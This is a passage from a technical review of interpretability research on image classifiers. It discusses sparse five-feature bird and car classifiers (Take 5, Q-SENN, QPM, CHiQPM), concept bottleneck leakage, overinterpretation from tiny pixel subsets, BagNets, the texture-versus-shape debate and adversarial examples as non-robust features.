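How the label relates to the image mattered more. Doctors diagnose a cataract by looking at the lens, so a network that recognises cataracts can use features that already have names. Nothing in a retinal photograph defines a person's sex, nor does anything in an X-ray define race. Race can affect an X-ray only indirectly, for example through healthcare, nutrition or how staff position the patient, and these influences can vary between hospitals. A short list of features for race that works at one hospital may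 therefore fail at another, even if the network stays accurate.

Features are also easier to name when they are easy to see. Eyeliner has a clear edge and sits in one place, whereas more conspicuous bones or a darker retina involve gradual changes over a large area. But small features can be hard to name too. The BagNet's evidence of sex came from small patches around the macula, and nobody could say what differed between the sexes in those patches.

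Explaining a feature sometimes requires information from outside the image. A thick pale ring around the cornea is usually associated with age, as is higher blood sugar, yet the classifier predicted a lower probability of high blood sugar when the ring was thicker. Doctors easily recognised the ring but had expected the opposite effect. Researchers who knew the dataset suggested that the result arose because the photographs came from a diabetes screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained tended to be healthier.

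## Bird and car classifiers limited to five features per class

The explanations of medical classifiers all started from networks that were already trained and could use thousands of internal features. Researchers can instead build a classifier so that each decision uses only a few features. They usually test this on bird species and car models, because people can often point to the part that separates two similar classes. The standard bird collection, CUB-2011, has about 12,000 photographs of 200 species. Annotators marked which of 312 attributes, such as a red wing or a needle-shaped bill, they saw in each photograph.

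### Shortening the last step of an ordinary network

With 2,048 final features and 200 species, the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 409,600 weights. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the features of trained networks unchanged and refitted only this last step. Their method minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights $\beta$:

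$$\lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\Big]$$

The first term shrinks large weights. The second, which DiDAE also used to shortlist components of faces, sets many weights to exactly zero, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features.

On ImageNet, using only 20 to 30 features per class lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2% in the main comparison. Wong and colleagues then limited both the refitted and the ordinary network to the ten features with the largest weights for each class. The refitted network still got 69.8% right, while the ordinary one dropped to 58.5%. Without its top ten features, the ordinary network got 55.2% right, almost as many as with those ten alone. Someone who knows an ordinary network's ten most important features therefore still knows little about how well it can do without them.

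People also found the refitted network easier to predict. They saw pictures representing five of the features for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and chose which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time for the refitted network and 36% for the ordinary one, where chance was 33%. Much of the difference is probably because five features are a much larger share of the refitted network's 20 or 30 than of the ordinary network's 2,048.

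Wong and colleagues also checked some descriptions by intervention. Annotators had described one feature the network used for "ballplayer" as a chain-link fence, and when the researchers edited a fence into other pictures, the network changed its answer to "ballplayer". In over 30% of the network's mistakes on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer.

Most people still can't keep a list of 20 or 30 features in mind. Limiting each class to at most five features, without changing the features themselves, lowers accuracy on ImageNet to 58%.

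### Five features out of 50

In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) avoided most of this loss by retraining the features to suit the short list. They chose five features per class because psychological research suggests that people can consider about seven things at once, give or take two.

The researchers first train an ordinary network with 2,048 features. They then use a version of Wong and colleagues' method to select 50 of these features, adding one at a time and refitting the last layer after each addition. Next, they fit a last layer to the 50 features and keep only the largest weights, an average of five per class. They freeze this layer and train the rest of the network again, so that the features adapt to the classes that use them.

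The limit of 50 features in total matters as much as the limit of five per class. Without it, a network could develop one feature for each species, and explaining the label "bronzed cowbird" by its feature would only restate the label. Some ordinary networks come close to this. A ResNet-50 with one published set of weights classifies 66% of ImageNet pictures correctly using an average of 1.1 features per class. When 200 species use five features each from a total of 50, each feature is shared by an average of 20 species.

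Five features would also be of little use if they all responded to the same thing, so the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewards features for being active in different places:

$$\hat s^{\,k}_{ij}=\frac{\exp(A^k_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp(A^k_{i'j'})}\cdot\frac{f_k}{\max f}\cdot\frac{|w_{ck}|}{\lVert w_c\rVert_2},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{div}=-\sum_{i,j}\max_k \hat s^{\,k}_{ij}$$

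Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of feature map *k* at position (*i*, *j*), $f_k$ is the map's average activation and $w_{ck}$ is its weight for the predicted class *c*. The first fraction turns each map into shares that add up to 1 over the picture. The other two fractions give more influence to features that are strongly active and important for the class. The sum includes only the largest value at each position. Suppose two equally important features are each active at a single position. Without the two scaling factors, the sum is 1 if they share the position and 2 if they don't. Training minimises the negative of this sum, so it favours features that are active at different positions.

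This raised the score for birds from 46.5% to 72.6% on a measure of how far the five main features highlight different places, which can range from 20% to 100%. The measure is nearly the same as the training term, so a large increase is unsurprising. Separate locations also don't guarantee separate meanings. The term discourages two features from responding to the colour and the size of the same eye, but it allows one feature to respond to beaks in some species and tails in others.

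The five-feature networks kept 97% to 100% of the accuracy of an ordinary network with 2,048 features. Accuracy went from 86.6% to 84.0% on CUB-2011, from 84.2% to 81.7% on a larger bird collection, from 93.2% to 92.0% on cars and from 90.0% to 90.1% on aircraft. The aircraft comparison slightly understates the loss, because the same training term raised the full network's accuracy to 91.4%. The losses also look larger when measured by errors. On CUB-2011, the error rate rose by about a fifth, from 13.4% to 16.0%.

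Retraining the features made an especially large difference on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy with the 50 selected features from 44.8% to 72.8%, compared with 76.1% for the full network. The short rule therefore describes a new classifier with nearly the same accuracy and does not explain how the original network made its decisions.

### A cowbird as a sum of five terms

The weights in *Take 5* can take any value, so a feature can count strongly for one species and weakly for another. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) simplifies this by letting a feature only count for a class, count against it or be irrelevant to it. It also alternates several times between fitting the last layer and retraining the features.

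Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, gave every class exactly five features and every feature a weight of 1. A class score is then simply the sum of five activations. An optimisation program chooses the features and assigns them to classes by maximising

$$\sum_{c,d}a_{cd}\,w_{cd}\,s_d-\sum_{d,d'}r_{dd'}\,s_d\,s_{d'}+\sum_d b_d\,s_d$$

where $s_d$ is 1 if the program selects feature *d*, and $w_{cd}$ is 1 if it assigns that feature to class *c*. The first sum rewards features that correlate with their classes ($a_{cd}$), the second penalises similar features ($r_{dd'}$), and the third favours features that respond to a small part of the picture ($b_d$). No two classes may have the same five.

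Two similar blackbirds, the bronzed cowbird and the shiny cowbird, ended up with four features in common. The fifth feature of the bronzed cowbird responds to its red eye, which is also how birdwatchers tell the two apart. Suppose that in one photograph the shared features have activations of 1.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the red-eye feature has 1.1, and the shiny cowbird's own fifth feature has 0.2. (These values are invented.) The scores are

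$$\begin{aligned}\text{bronzed}&=1.2+0.9+0.8+0.6+1.1=4.6\\ \text{shiny}&=1.2+0.9+0.8+0.6+0.2=3.7\end{aligned}$$

The shared features separate cowbirds from most other birds, but they cancel out between the bronzed and shiny cowbirds, so only the difference between 1.1 and 0.2 matters. If a leaf hides the eye and the red-eye feature drops to 0.1, the bronzed cowbird's score falls to 3.6 and the network predicts "shiny cowbird".

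The real network makes this kind of mistake. Norrenbrock and colleagues show photographs of bronzed cowbirds without a visible red eye that the network confused with other species. On ImageNet, the lists for Dobermans and Rottweilers differ only in a feature for the head, and the network mixed up the two breeds when the head was hidden or at an awkward angle. The researchers picked these pictures as examples, so they don't show how often the rule predicts a mistake. Still, someone who had read the two lists could have predicted which photographs would cause trouble, which most heat maps don't make possible.

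### Accuracy and interpretability scores

Few pairs of classes in QPM shared four of their five features, so *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) required this overlap for many of the classes that were most similar in the original network. The table compares the four designs, all built on ResNet-50 with 50 features in total and five per class. The second row is an ordinary network with only its last layer refitted.

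| Model | Birds | Cars | ImageNet | Clear on/off features (birds) | Similar lists for similar birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% | 74.4% | 34.0% |
| Last layer refitted, five features | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% | 74.0% | 2.5% |
| Take 5 | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% | 87.2% | 29.2% |
| Q-SENN | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% | 93.0% | 23.4% |
| QPM | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% | 96.0% | 47.9% |
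| CHiQPM | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% | 99.9% | 75.0% |

The first three columns give accuracy. They differ slightly from the earlier figures because the researchers prepared the pictures differently, for instance by cropping the bird photographs to the bird. The five-feature limit still lowers accuracy slightly, by 1.3 percentage points for birds and 0.8 for ImageNet.

For the fourth column, the researchers fit two bell curves to each feature's activations and measure how little the curves overlap. A score of 99.9% means the features are almost always clearly on or off, but it doesn't show that a person would recognise what turns them on.

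The last column measures how similar the network's feature lists are for the 25 pairs of species that are most similar according to the human annotations. Two lists can share at most four of their five features, which gives a similarity of 0.8. The annotated similarity of the two cowbirds is 0.97, so such a pair can score at most 0.8/0.97, or 82%. CHiQPM's 75.0% is close to this limit. Part of the increase over QPM comes from the new requirement that many pairs share four features. But the network's own similarities determined which pairs had to share them, so the score does show that these similarities match the annotators' descriptions fairly well.

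CHiQPM can also return a group of species when a photograph is unclear. It ranks the features of the most likely species by activation, then adds other species that share the strongest ones. For a bronzed cowbird with a pale, barely visible red eye, it returned several black birds, including the right one. To include the right species 88% of the time, it needed an average of 1.22 species per photograph, while a standard method that ignores shared features needed 1.16. For 95%, it needed 9.05, almost four times the standard method's 2.41, though Norrenbrock and colleagues describe the results as competitive.

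### Who decided that the feature is a red eye?

These methods reduce the last layer for birds from 409,600 weights to about 1,000, but each of the 50 features is still computed by the whole network below that layer, which has more than 20 million weights. The weighted sum that scores each class is easy to follow only if the reader knows what each feature represents.

*Take 5* compares one network's features with the bird annotations by measuring how much a feature's average activation rises when an attribute is present, relative to the feature's full range. Some features matched colours, and one matched a needle-shaped bill and had a weight for all four species that often have one. Others didn't match any particular attribute. The paper also examines an aircraft feature by hand and concludes that it detects four engines, though it may also respond to propellers. It acknowledges that naming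 all the features is still difficult.

*Q-SENN* automated the naming with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The method names each feature after the attribute whose description best fits the photographs that activate it. The researchers then used the human annotations to rank all 312 attributes for each feature. The name CLIP chose ranked 43rd on average. Random names would average 156.5, so CLIP's names are better than chance but typically far from the best available. CLIP did better at choosing within a category, such as wing colour. The paper also says that experiments with people are still needed to measure how interpretable the network is.

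The meaning of the red-eye feature is less certain than the cowbird example suggests. When the researchers compared only the two cowbirds, the feature's activation rose by almost four times its average if annotators had marked a red eye. Across all 200 species, the feature lost this sensitivity because it also responds to other things in less similar birds. *QPM* states that its features are generally polysemantic in this way. Another line of research tries to address this by splitting such features into large dictionaries of more specific ones. "Red eye" is therefore a good name for the feature when the choice is between the two cowbirds, but not when a gull activates it. The problem is probably worse on ImageNet, where 1,000 classes share 50 features and each feature is used by 100 classes on average.

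The published alignment scores depend on how rare a feature is as well as how well it matches an attribute, so they don't show how good the names are overall. The score is the rise in a feature's activation when its best-matching attribute is present, divided by the feature's average activation. On birds, it is 1.0 for an ordinary network, 1.9 for Take 5 and 2.2 for Q-SENN. A feature that detects its attribute perfectly would score 2 if the attribute is present in half of all photographs and 10 if it is present in a tenth. By this measure, simplifying the rule may even have made the features harder to name, since Q-SENN scored 3.1 without the step that makes all its weights equal.

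The coverage of the names would be more informative. The five features account for 100% of a species' score by definition, just as the seven part scores did in Rao and colleagues' attractiveness network. If the features vary independently, and the property that names feature *j* explains a share $R_j^2$ of that feature's variance $V_j$ and nothing about the others, the names cover

$$\frac{\sum_j V_j R_j^2}{\sum_j V_j}$$

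of the score. With equal variances and shares of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, they cover 50%. A person who reads this explanation as "red eye, black neck, short bill" and so on would then miss half of what moves the score, although the list is short and the sum is exact. CUB-2011 has the annotations for such a calculation, but the published scores don't include it.

### Features with names from the start

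In concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, researchers first choose named attributes, and the network learns to predict them from the photograph. A second, simpler model then predicts the species from those attributes alone. The bird models in these comparisons use 112 annotated attributes, so although every term has a name, each decision uses many more than five terms.

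An attribute's name may still hide information that the second model uses. The network usually gives each attribute a score between 0 and 1. Suppose two species both have red eyes, but one scores 0.95 and the other 0.75. A person reading the explanation sees "red eye" in both cases, while the second model can separate the species by checking whether the score is above 0.85. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) found that features in such models can carry this kind of extra information, a problem known as leakage. Work by Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) and Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022), which *Take 5* cites, suggests that leakage arises when both parts of the model are trained together. The first part can then learn to output whatever helps the second.

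Training the two parts separately removes this incentive but lowers accuracy. With Inception-v3, which gets 82.3% of CUB-2011 right without any restriction, a concept bottleneck model reached 80.1% when trained as a whole and 76.0% when its parts were trained separately. The difference of about four points is not an exact measure of leakage, because joint training can also improve the attribute predictions themselves, for instance by making the network more accurate on attributes that separate similar species. Another variant, which adds unnamed features to the named ones, reached 82.3% but no longer guarantees that every term has a name. Marconato and colleagues (2022) instead tried to keep the information in different features separate, and according to *Q-SENN* this made the features match their names more closely.

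Rounding every attribute to yes or no would close the channel in the red-eye example, but it would not help if the network gave the right answer for the wrong reason. The TravelingBirds collection shows how easily this happens. Each species appears in front of its own type of background in the training pictures, but the backgrounds are random in the test pictures. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 models trained and tested on each collection.

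| Model | Original photographs | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.7% | 39.4% |
| Last layer refitted, five features | 77.7% | 36.0% |
| Concept bottleneck, trained as a whole | 82.2% | 36.9% |
| Take 5 | 85.7% | 64.1% |
| Q-SENN | 85.9% | 67.3% |

On new backgrounds, the concept bottleneck model did no better than the ordinary network, even though all its features are named after bird attributes. If those features responded only to the bird, a new background would have made little difference. A feature labeled "red wing" can respond to the background instead of the wing if the red-winged species in the training pictures always appear in front of the same few backgrounds.

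The networks with five retrained features, none of them named in advance, depended much less on the background. Norrenbrock and colleagues attribute this to sharing, since a feature that has to work for many species can't easily rely on the background of one. Refitting only the last layer did not reduce this dependence, so a short rule is not enough. Q-SENN's accuracy was still almost 19 points lower than on the original photographs, which suggests that some of its features also respond to the background.

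## Object classifiers that decide on fragments people cannot read

Limiting a bird classifier to five features keeps its explanations short, but short explanations only help if people can understand them. Ordinary object classifiers can stay confident about a picture after almost all its pixels are removed, even when the remaining pixels mean nothing to a person. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) call this overinterpretation in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*.

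### Searching for a few sufficient pixels

Their method looks for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels *S* that is enough for a confident prediction by itself:

$$f_c(x_S)\ge\tau$$

Here $x_S$ is the picture with every pixel outside *S* masked, $f_c$ is the network's probability for the class it originally predicted, and $\tau$ is a chosen threshold, such as 99%. A program tries masking each remaining pixel by replacing it with the average value over all pictures, then leaves masked the one that lowers the probability least. It repeats this until every pixel is masked, then restores the pixels in reverse order until the probability reaches $\tau$.

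This search works for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes, birds and ships. For one 299 × 299 pixel ImageNet picture, it would take about 4 billion runs of the network. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore used a faster version that ranks the pixels by their gradients and removes 100 at a time.

On CIFAR-10, three networks needed an average of only 2.2% to 2.5% of an image's pixels, or about 22 to 26 out of 1,024, to be 99% confident. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed 9% on average to be 90% confident, and the average by class ranged from 1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds. In a photograph of a pizza, most of the pixels it needed were on the edge of the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

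Networks are often overconfident, which could make these subsets too small. But when Carter and colleagues corrected the confidence of two of the CIFAR-10 networks, the average subset grew to only 2.9% of the image for one and 3.5% for the other.

### Networks trained on 5% of the pixels

To check whether such fragments contain real information about the label, the researchers kept only the 5% of pixels that remained longest in each CIFAR-10 picture, and 10% in each ImageNet picture. They trained new networks on these fragments and tested them on fragments of new pictures. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen pixels. The table gives the accuracy of one type of network on each collection.

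| Trained on | Tested on | CIFAR-10 (ResNet18) | ImageNet (Inception v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pictures | Full pictures | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Full pictures | Selected pixels | 94.8% | 73.9% |
| Full pictures | Random pixels | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| Selected pixels | Selected pixels | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Random pixels | Random pixels | 51.3% | 64.5% |

People did far worse on the CIFAR-10 fragments. Four volunteers classified 100 pictures and got 19% right when they saw 5% of the pixels, 40% when they saw 30%, and 68% when they saw half. Random guessing would get 10% right, and people get about 94% right with the full pictures. The volunteers saw the pixels that mattered most to a network, so these figures don't show how many pixels people would need if the pixels were chosen to help them.

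Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments are valid statistical patterns in the data, which the networks have learned to use. The results for the new networks are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because which pixels are kept can reveal the label. If the search tended to keep pixels on the left for cats and on the right for dogs, a new network could tell them apart by the position of the gaps, even if the colours of the remaining pixels carried no information. To avoid revealing the label, the researchers ran the search on the original network's prediction instead. But that prediction is right about 95% of the time, which is also the accuracy the new networks reached. Giving all the selected pixels the same colour and training a network on their positions alone would measure this effect.

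Other results also suggest that the fragments are partly a product of the search. One ResNet18 classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same pictures from different starting weights, got only 25.8% of them right. Some of the edited faces described earlier likewise changed only one network's label. The location of the pixels depends on the method too. One CIFAR-10 network seemed to rely more on pixels along the bottom edge until the researchers changed how the search broke ties, and the faster search picked more pixels near the edges than the original. Since the ImageNet results come from the faster search, the many sufficient pixels along the borders of those photographs may be partly due to the method.

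On ImageNet, the random pixels are surprisingly informative, but this is not very hard to explain. A tenth of the picture is about 8,900 pixels, about as many as in a 95 × 95 thumbnail, and a network can learn from that. The selected pixels improved on the random ones by only 7 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 fragments are more striking because they have only about 50 pixels each.

The experiment shows that a small set of pixels can be enough for a confident prediction even when those pixels mean almost nothing to a person. The network may not rely on just those pixels when it has the whole picture, since many other subsets may also be enough.

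### Averaging networks and dropping pixels

One of two remedies Carter and colleagues tried was averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks. A fragment that produces a confident prediction from one network rarely does so from another, so more pixels are needed for the average to reach high confidence. Averaging five ResNet18s also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 96.1%.

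The other remedy, input dropout, deletes a random 20% of the pixels from every picture during training and testing. This lowered the three networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, but raised their accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted ones by 5 to 6 points. The sufficient subsets grew with this remedy too.

The researchers treat larger subsets as a sign of more meaningful evidence because people recognised more pictures when they saw more pixels. But they didn't ask anyone to classify the larger subsets that these remedies produced. People still got almost a third of the pictures wrong when they saw half of the pixels, so a subset can grow a lot before it becomes readable.

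Subset size may still help to find mistakes, because wrongly classified pictures had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones. The networks were less confident about the wrongly classified pictures, but this can't explain the difference, because lower confidence would normally require keeping more pixels.

### Adding up evidence from small patches

Scattered pixels are hard to interpret, but a small intact patch may show a beak or a letter. Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced BagNets, which classify images from such patches, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. The same kind of network was later used to predict sex from patches of the retina. They replaced most of a ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, so that each final feature depends on only a small square of the picture. A BagNet only averages the scores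 of its patches, so their arrangement doesn't matter. For example, a picture of five separate wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

Brendel and Bethge tested patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide in pictures 224 pixels wide, so the largest patch covered about 2% of the picture. They counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's five highest-scoring classes. By this measure, accuracy was 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about as good as AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%.

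The highest-scoring patches often had an obvious meaning, though not always the expected one. The evidence for "tench", a large fish, was often fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers in the photographs hold up their catch. The classifier identified book jackets by their text, so it confused them with T-shirts and websites. It identified grooms mainly by the place where a suit meets a neck. It labeled one photograph of a cleaver "granny smith" because of pieces of green cucumber, which resemble the edge of an apple when the patches are seen by themselves.

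These patches explain BagNets, and Brendel and Bethge argue that ordinary networks work in a similar way. The class scores of the BagNet with 33-pixel patches had a correlation of 0.88 with those of VGG-16. Squaring this gives 77%, which is unusually close to a measure of coverage, although it relates VGG-16's output to another network's scores and not to a list of named features. Two accurate networks will also agree to some extent because they learned the same labels, and Brendel and Bethge call the correlation only a first hint.

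They therefore compared the networks in other ways. They rearranged photographs to keep the local patterns but lose the overall shape. This lowered VGG-16's accuracy only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the altered pictures much harder. They also masked the 100 small squares ranked highest in a BagNet's map, about an eighth of the picture. The average probability that VGG-16 gave its leading class fell to between 0.15 and 0.19, depending on the BagNet. Masking the squares chosen by the best of four attribution methods with full access to VGG-16 lowered it to 0.16.

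More accurate networks behave less like BagNets. In a BagNet, the effect of masking several distant patches together equals the sum of the effects of masking each one separately. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but much less true of deeper networks such as ResNet-152. A list of patches describes those deeper networks less well, because the effect of one part of the picture depends on the other parts.

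Even where patches explain the output, it takes many of them to do so. Brendel and Bethge conclude that the networks base their decisions on a large number of weak local regularities. Fingers help explain "tench", but each of the other 999 ImageNet classes has its own patches, and a typical score is an average over many patches.

### Texture or shape?

Classifiers would be simpler to describe if one kind of cue dominated in every class. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the pictures with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People and four networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories.

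When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. ResNet-50 labeled the image of a cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant.

The preference for texture depended on the training pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its share of shape answers rose to 81%. BagNets with 9-pixel patches had a top-five accuracy of only 10% on the repainted pictures, compared with 70% on the original photographs.

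For several years, the experiment was the standard evidence that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the pictures favoured texture. The borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object, and it included colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

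Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from 800 pictures in the same 16 categories, instead of making cues compete. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt its global shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the 20 human participants and the networks kept.

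| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network, while the CLIP model here uses a transformer instead. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance.

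The comparison is uneven, though, because the edits differ in strength. The researchers measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left 18% of the shape. A network could depend equally on both cues and still lose more accuracy from the shuffling. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. The researchers acknowledge that neither edit removes a cue completely and that the edits can introduce artifacts.

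The results fit the BagNet findings better than the opposing titles suggest. In a 6 × 6 grid, each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel patches lie entirely within one tile and stay intact after shuffling. In a 3 × 3 grid, about 43% do. A network that adds up evidence from such patches would therefore cope fairly well with the coarse shuffle and badly with the fine one, much as the basic ResNet-50 did. Whether to call a patch of fur with part of an ear "texture" or "local shape" is partly a matter of definition.

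A more recent critique, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the original mixed pictures are hard to recognise. When 88 people tried to identify the texture, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the shape, it was 0.73. People may therefore have chosen the shape partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

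The critique also points out that a ratio doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. It also faults Burgert and colleagues for not fully accounting for fine-grained texture.

The features that classifiers rely on also vary with the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on medical pictures, the harm from removing colour stood out most, while networks for aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture. "Local shape" may be a fair summary for networks trained on everyday photographs, but it is too broad to show which shapes count towards which label.

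### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks also use features that people can't see at all, unlike fur, fingers or the edge of a plate. They start from adversarial examples, the imperceptibly altered pictures that fool a network. They suggest that the alterations change features that help to predict the label, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as malfunctions.

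They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes labeled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robust if it remains useful after the most damaging alteration *δ* from a set Δ of permitted small changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

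Non-robust features are useful in ordinary pictures but fail the second test.

A hypothetical example shows how changes too small to see can greatly affect a feature. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. Suppose a feature adds them all up, each with a plus or minus sign, and the values vary independently with a standard deviation of 50. The sum then has a standard deviation of √3,072 × 50, or about 2,770. Changing every value by one step, which nobody would notice, can shift the sum by 3,072, or 1.1 standard deviations. If the feature had a correlation of 0.3 with the label, the altered pictures would have an average *y f* of 0.3 − 1.1 = −0.8, so the feature would now strongly indicate the wrong class.

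To show that such features exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on labels that look wrong. For example, they altered a picture of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on normal, correctly labeled pictures.

With wrong labels chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it got 87.9% right, compared with 96.6%. In a stricter version, every picture in a class received the same wrong label, so that all dogs were labeled cats, for instance. A network that learned from the visible animal would call every new dog a cat. The new networks nevertheless got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.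 They must have learned "cat" largely from the faint alterations, and the same faint patterns must occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with unrelated pictures and adjusted each one until its final activations in a network that resists adversarial examples matched those of a training picture. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had good accuracy and considerable resistance to adversarial examples, apparently because the invisible features no longer predicted the label.

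### What invisible features mean for a list of visible ones

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that nobody can faithfully explain a network in terms people understand while it relies on features people cannot see. That is true of a complete explanation, but a partial one can still accurately describe the visible features a network uses. The experiments don't measure how much of an ordinary network's output depends on the invisible features. Those features can produce 63.3% accuracy without help from visible ones, but that figure is not their share of the score when both are present.

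High coverage wouldn't show that a network uses the listed features either. Suppose that a network's score depends entirely on an invisible feature and not on a visible one such as pointed ears, and that each feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the label. If the two features are related only through the label, their correlation with each other is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the ears would cover 66% of the variance in the score. The list would look successful on ordinary photographs, but it would predict no change when an adversarial alteration to the invisible feature turned "cat" into "dog".

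Invisible features also complicate experiments that edit pictures. A generator that enlarges someone's eyes may slightly change thousands of other pixels, and those changes could affect the classifier's score. Checking the edited picture on a second network, as Bender and colleagues did with faces, doesn't fully rule this out, because adversarial alterations made for one network often fool others too. Ilyas and colleagues think this happens because different networks learn similar invisible features. In their tests, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types of network that had learned most from the mislabeled pictures.

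### Bugs as well as features

Later work has narrowed the claim but has not overturned the main experiment. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh found that visible features in the randomly relabeled pictures give a little information about the new labels, which could account for a small part of the 63.3%. This objection is weaker against the stricter version, where the visible features point to the wrong answer.

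Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that don't carry over to other networks, and found that training on them does not produce a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws in one set of weights that are unrelated to useful patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that adversarial examples could come from either bugs or useful patterns. The difference matters for explaining a network because a bug reveals little about how the network classifies ordinary pictures, whereas an invisible feature also contributes to those decisions.

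*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether invisible features should count as real. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, not just the labels of one task. This is a reasonable test of what a network has learned about objects, but it is less relevant to explaining a given classifier, which may depend on a pattern that is useless for any other task.

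### Are adversarially trained networks easier to read?

If invisible features are the obstacle, one solution is to train networks not to use them. Adversarial training alters each training picture in the most damaging way permitted and teaches the network to give the correct label anyway. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction error. A feature that a tiny alteration can reverse now does more harm than good, so the network learns to rely on others. This can lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, since the discarded features were useful there.

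Tsipras and colleagues had found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people. Ilyas and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified case with two bell-shaped groups of data points, where they show that adversarial training can turn the classifier's gradient towards the line connecting the groups' centres. In pictures, this would make the gradient look more like the visible difference between the classes.

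Carter and colleagues nevertheless found unreadable sufficient subsets in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They show examples but don't report how well people could classify them, so the subsets may still have been somewhat more readable than an ordinary network's. The two findings are compatible because adversarial training protects only against small changes to a picture. Masking 95% of the pixels is a far larger change, and the training doesn't prevent the network from classifying confidently from the few dozen that remain.

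## Listing all the features an image model represents

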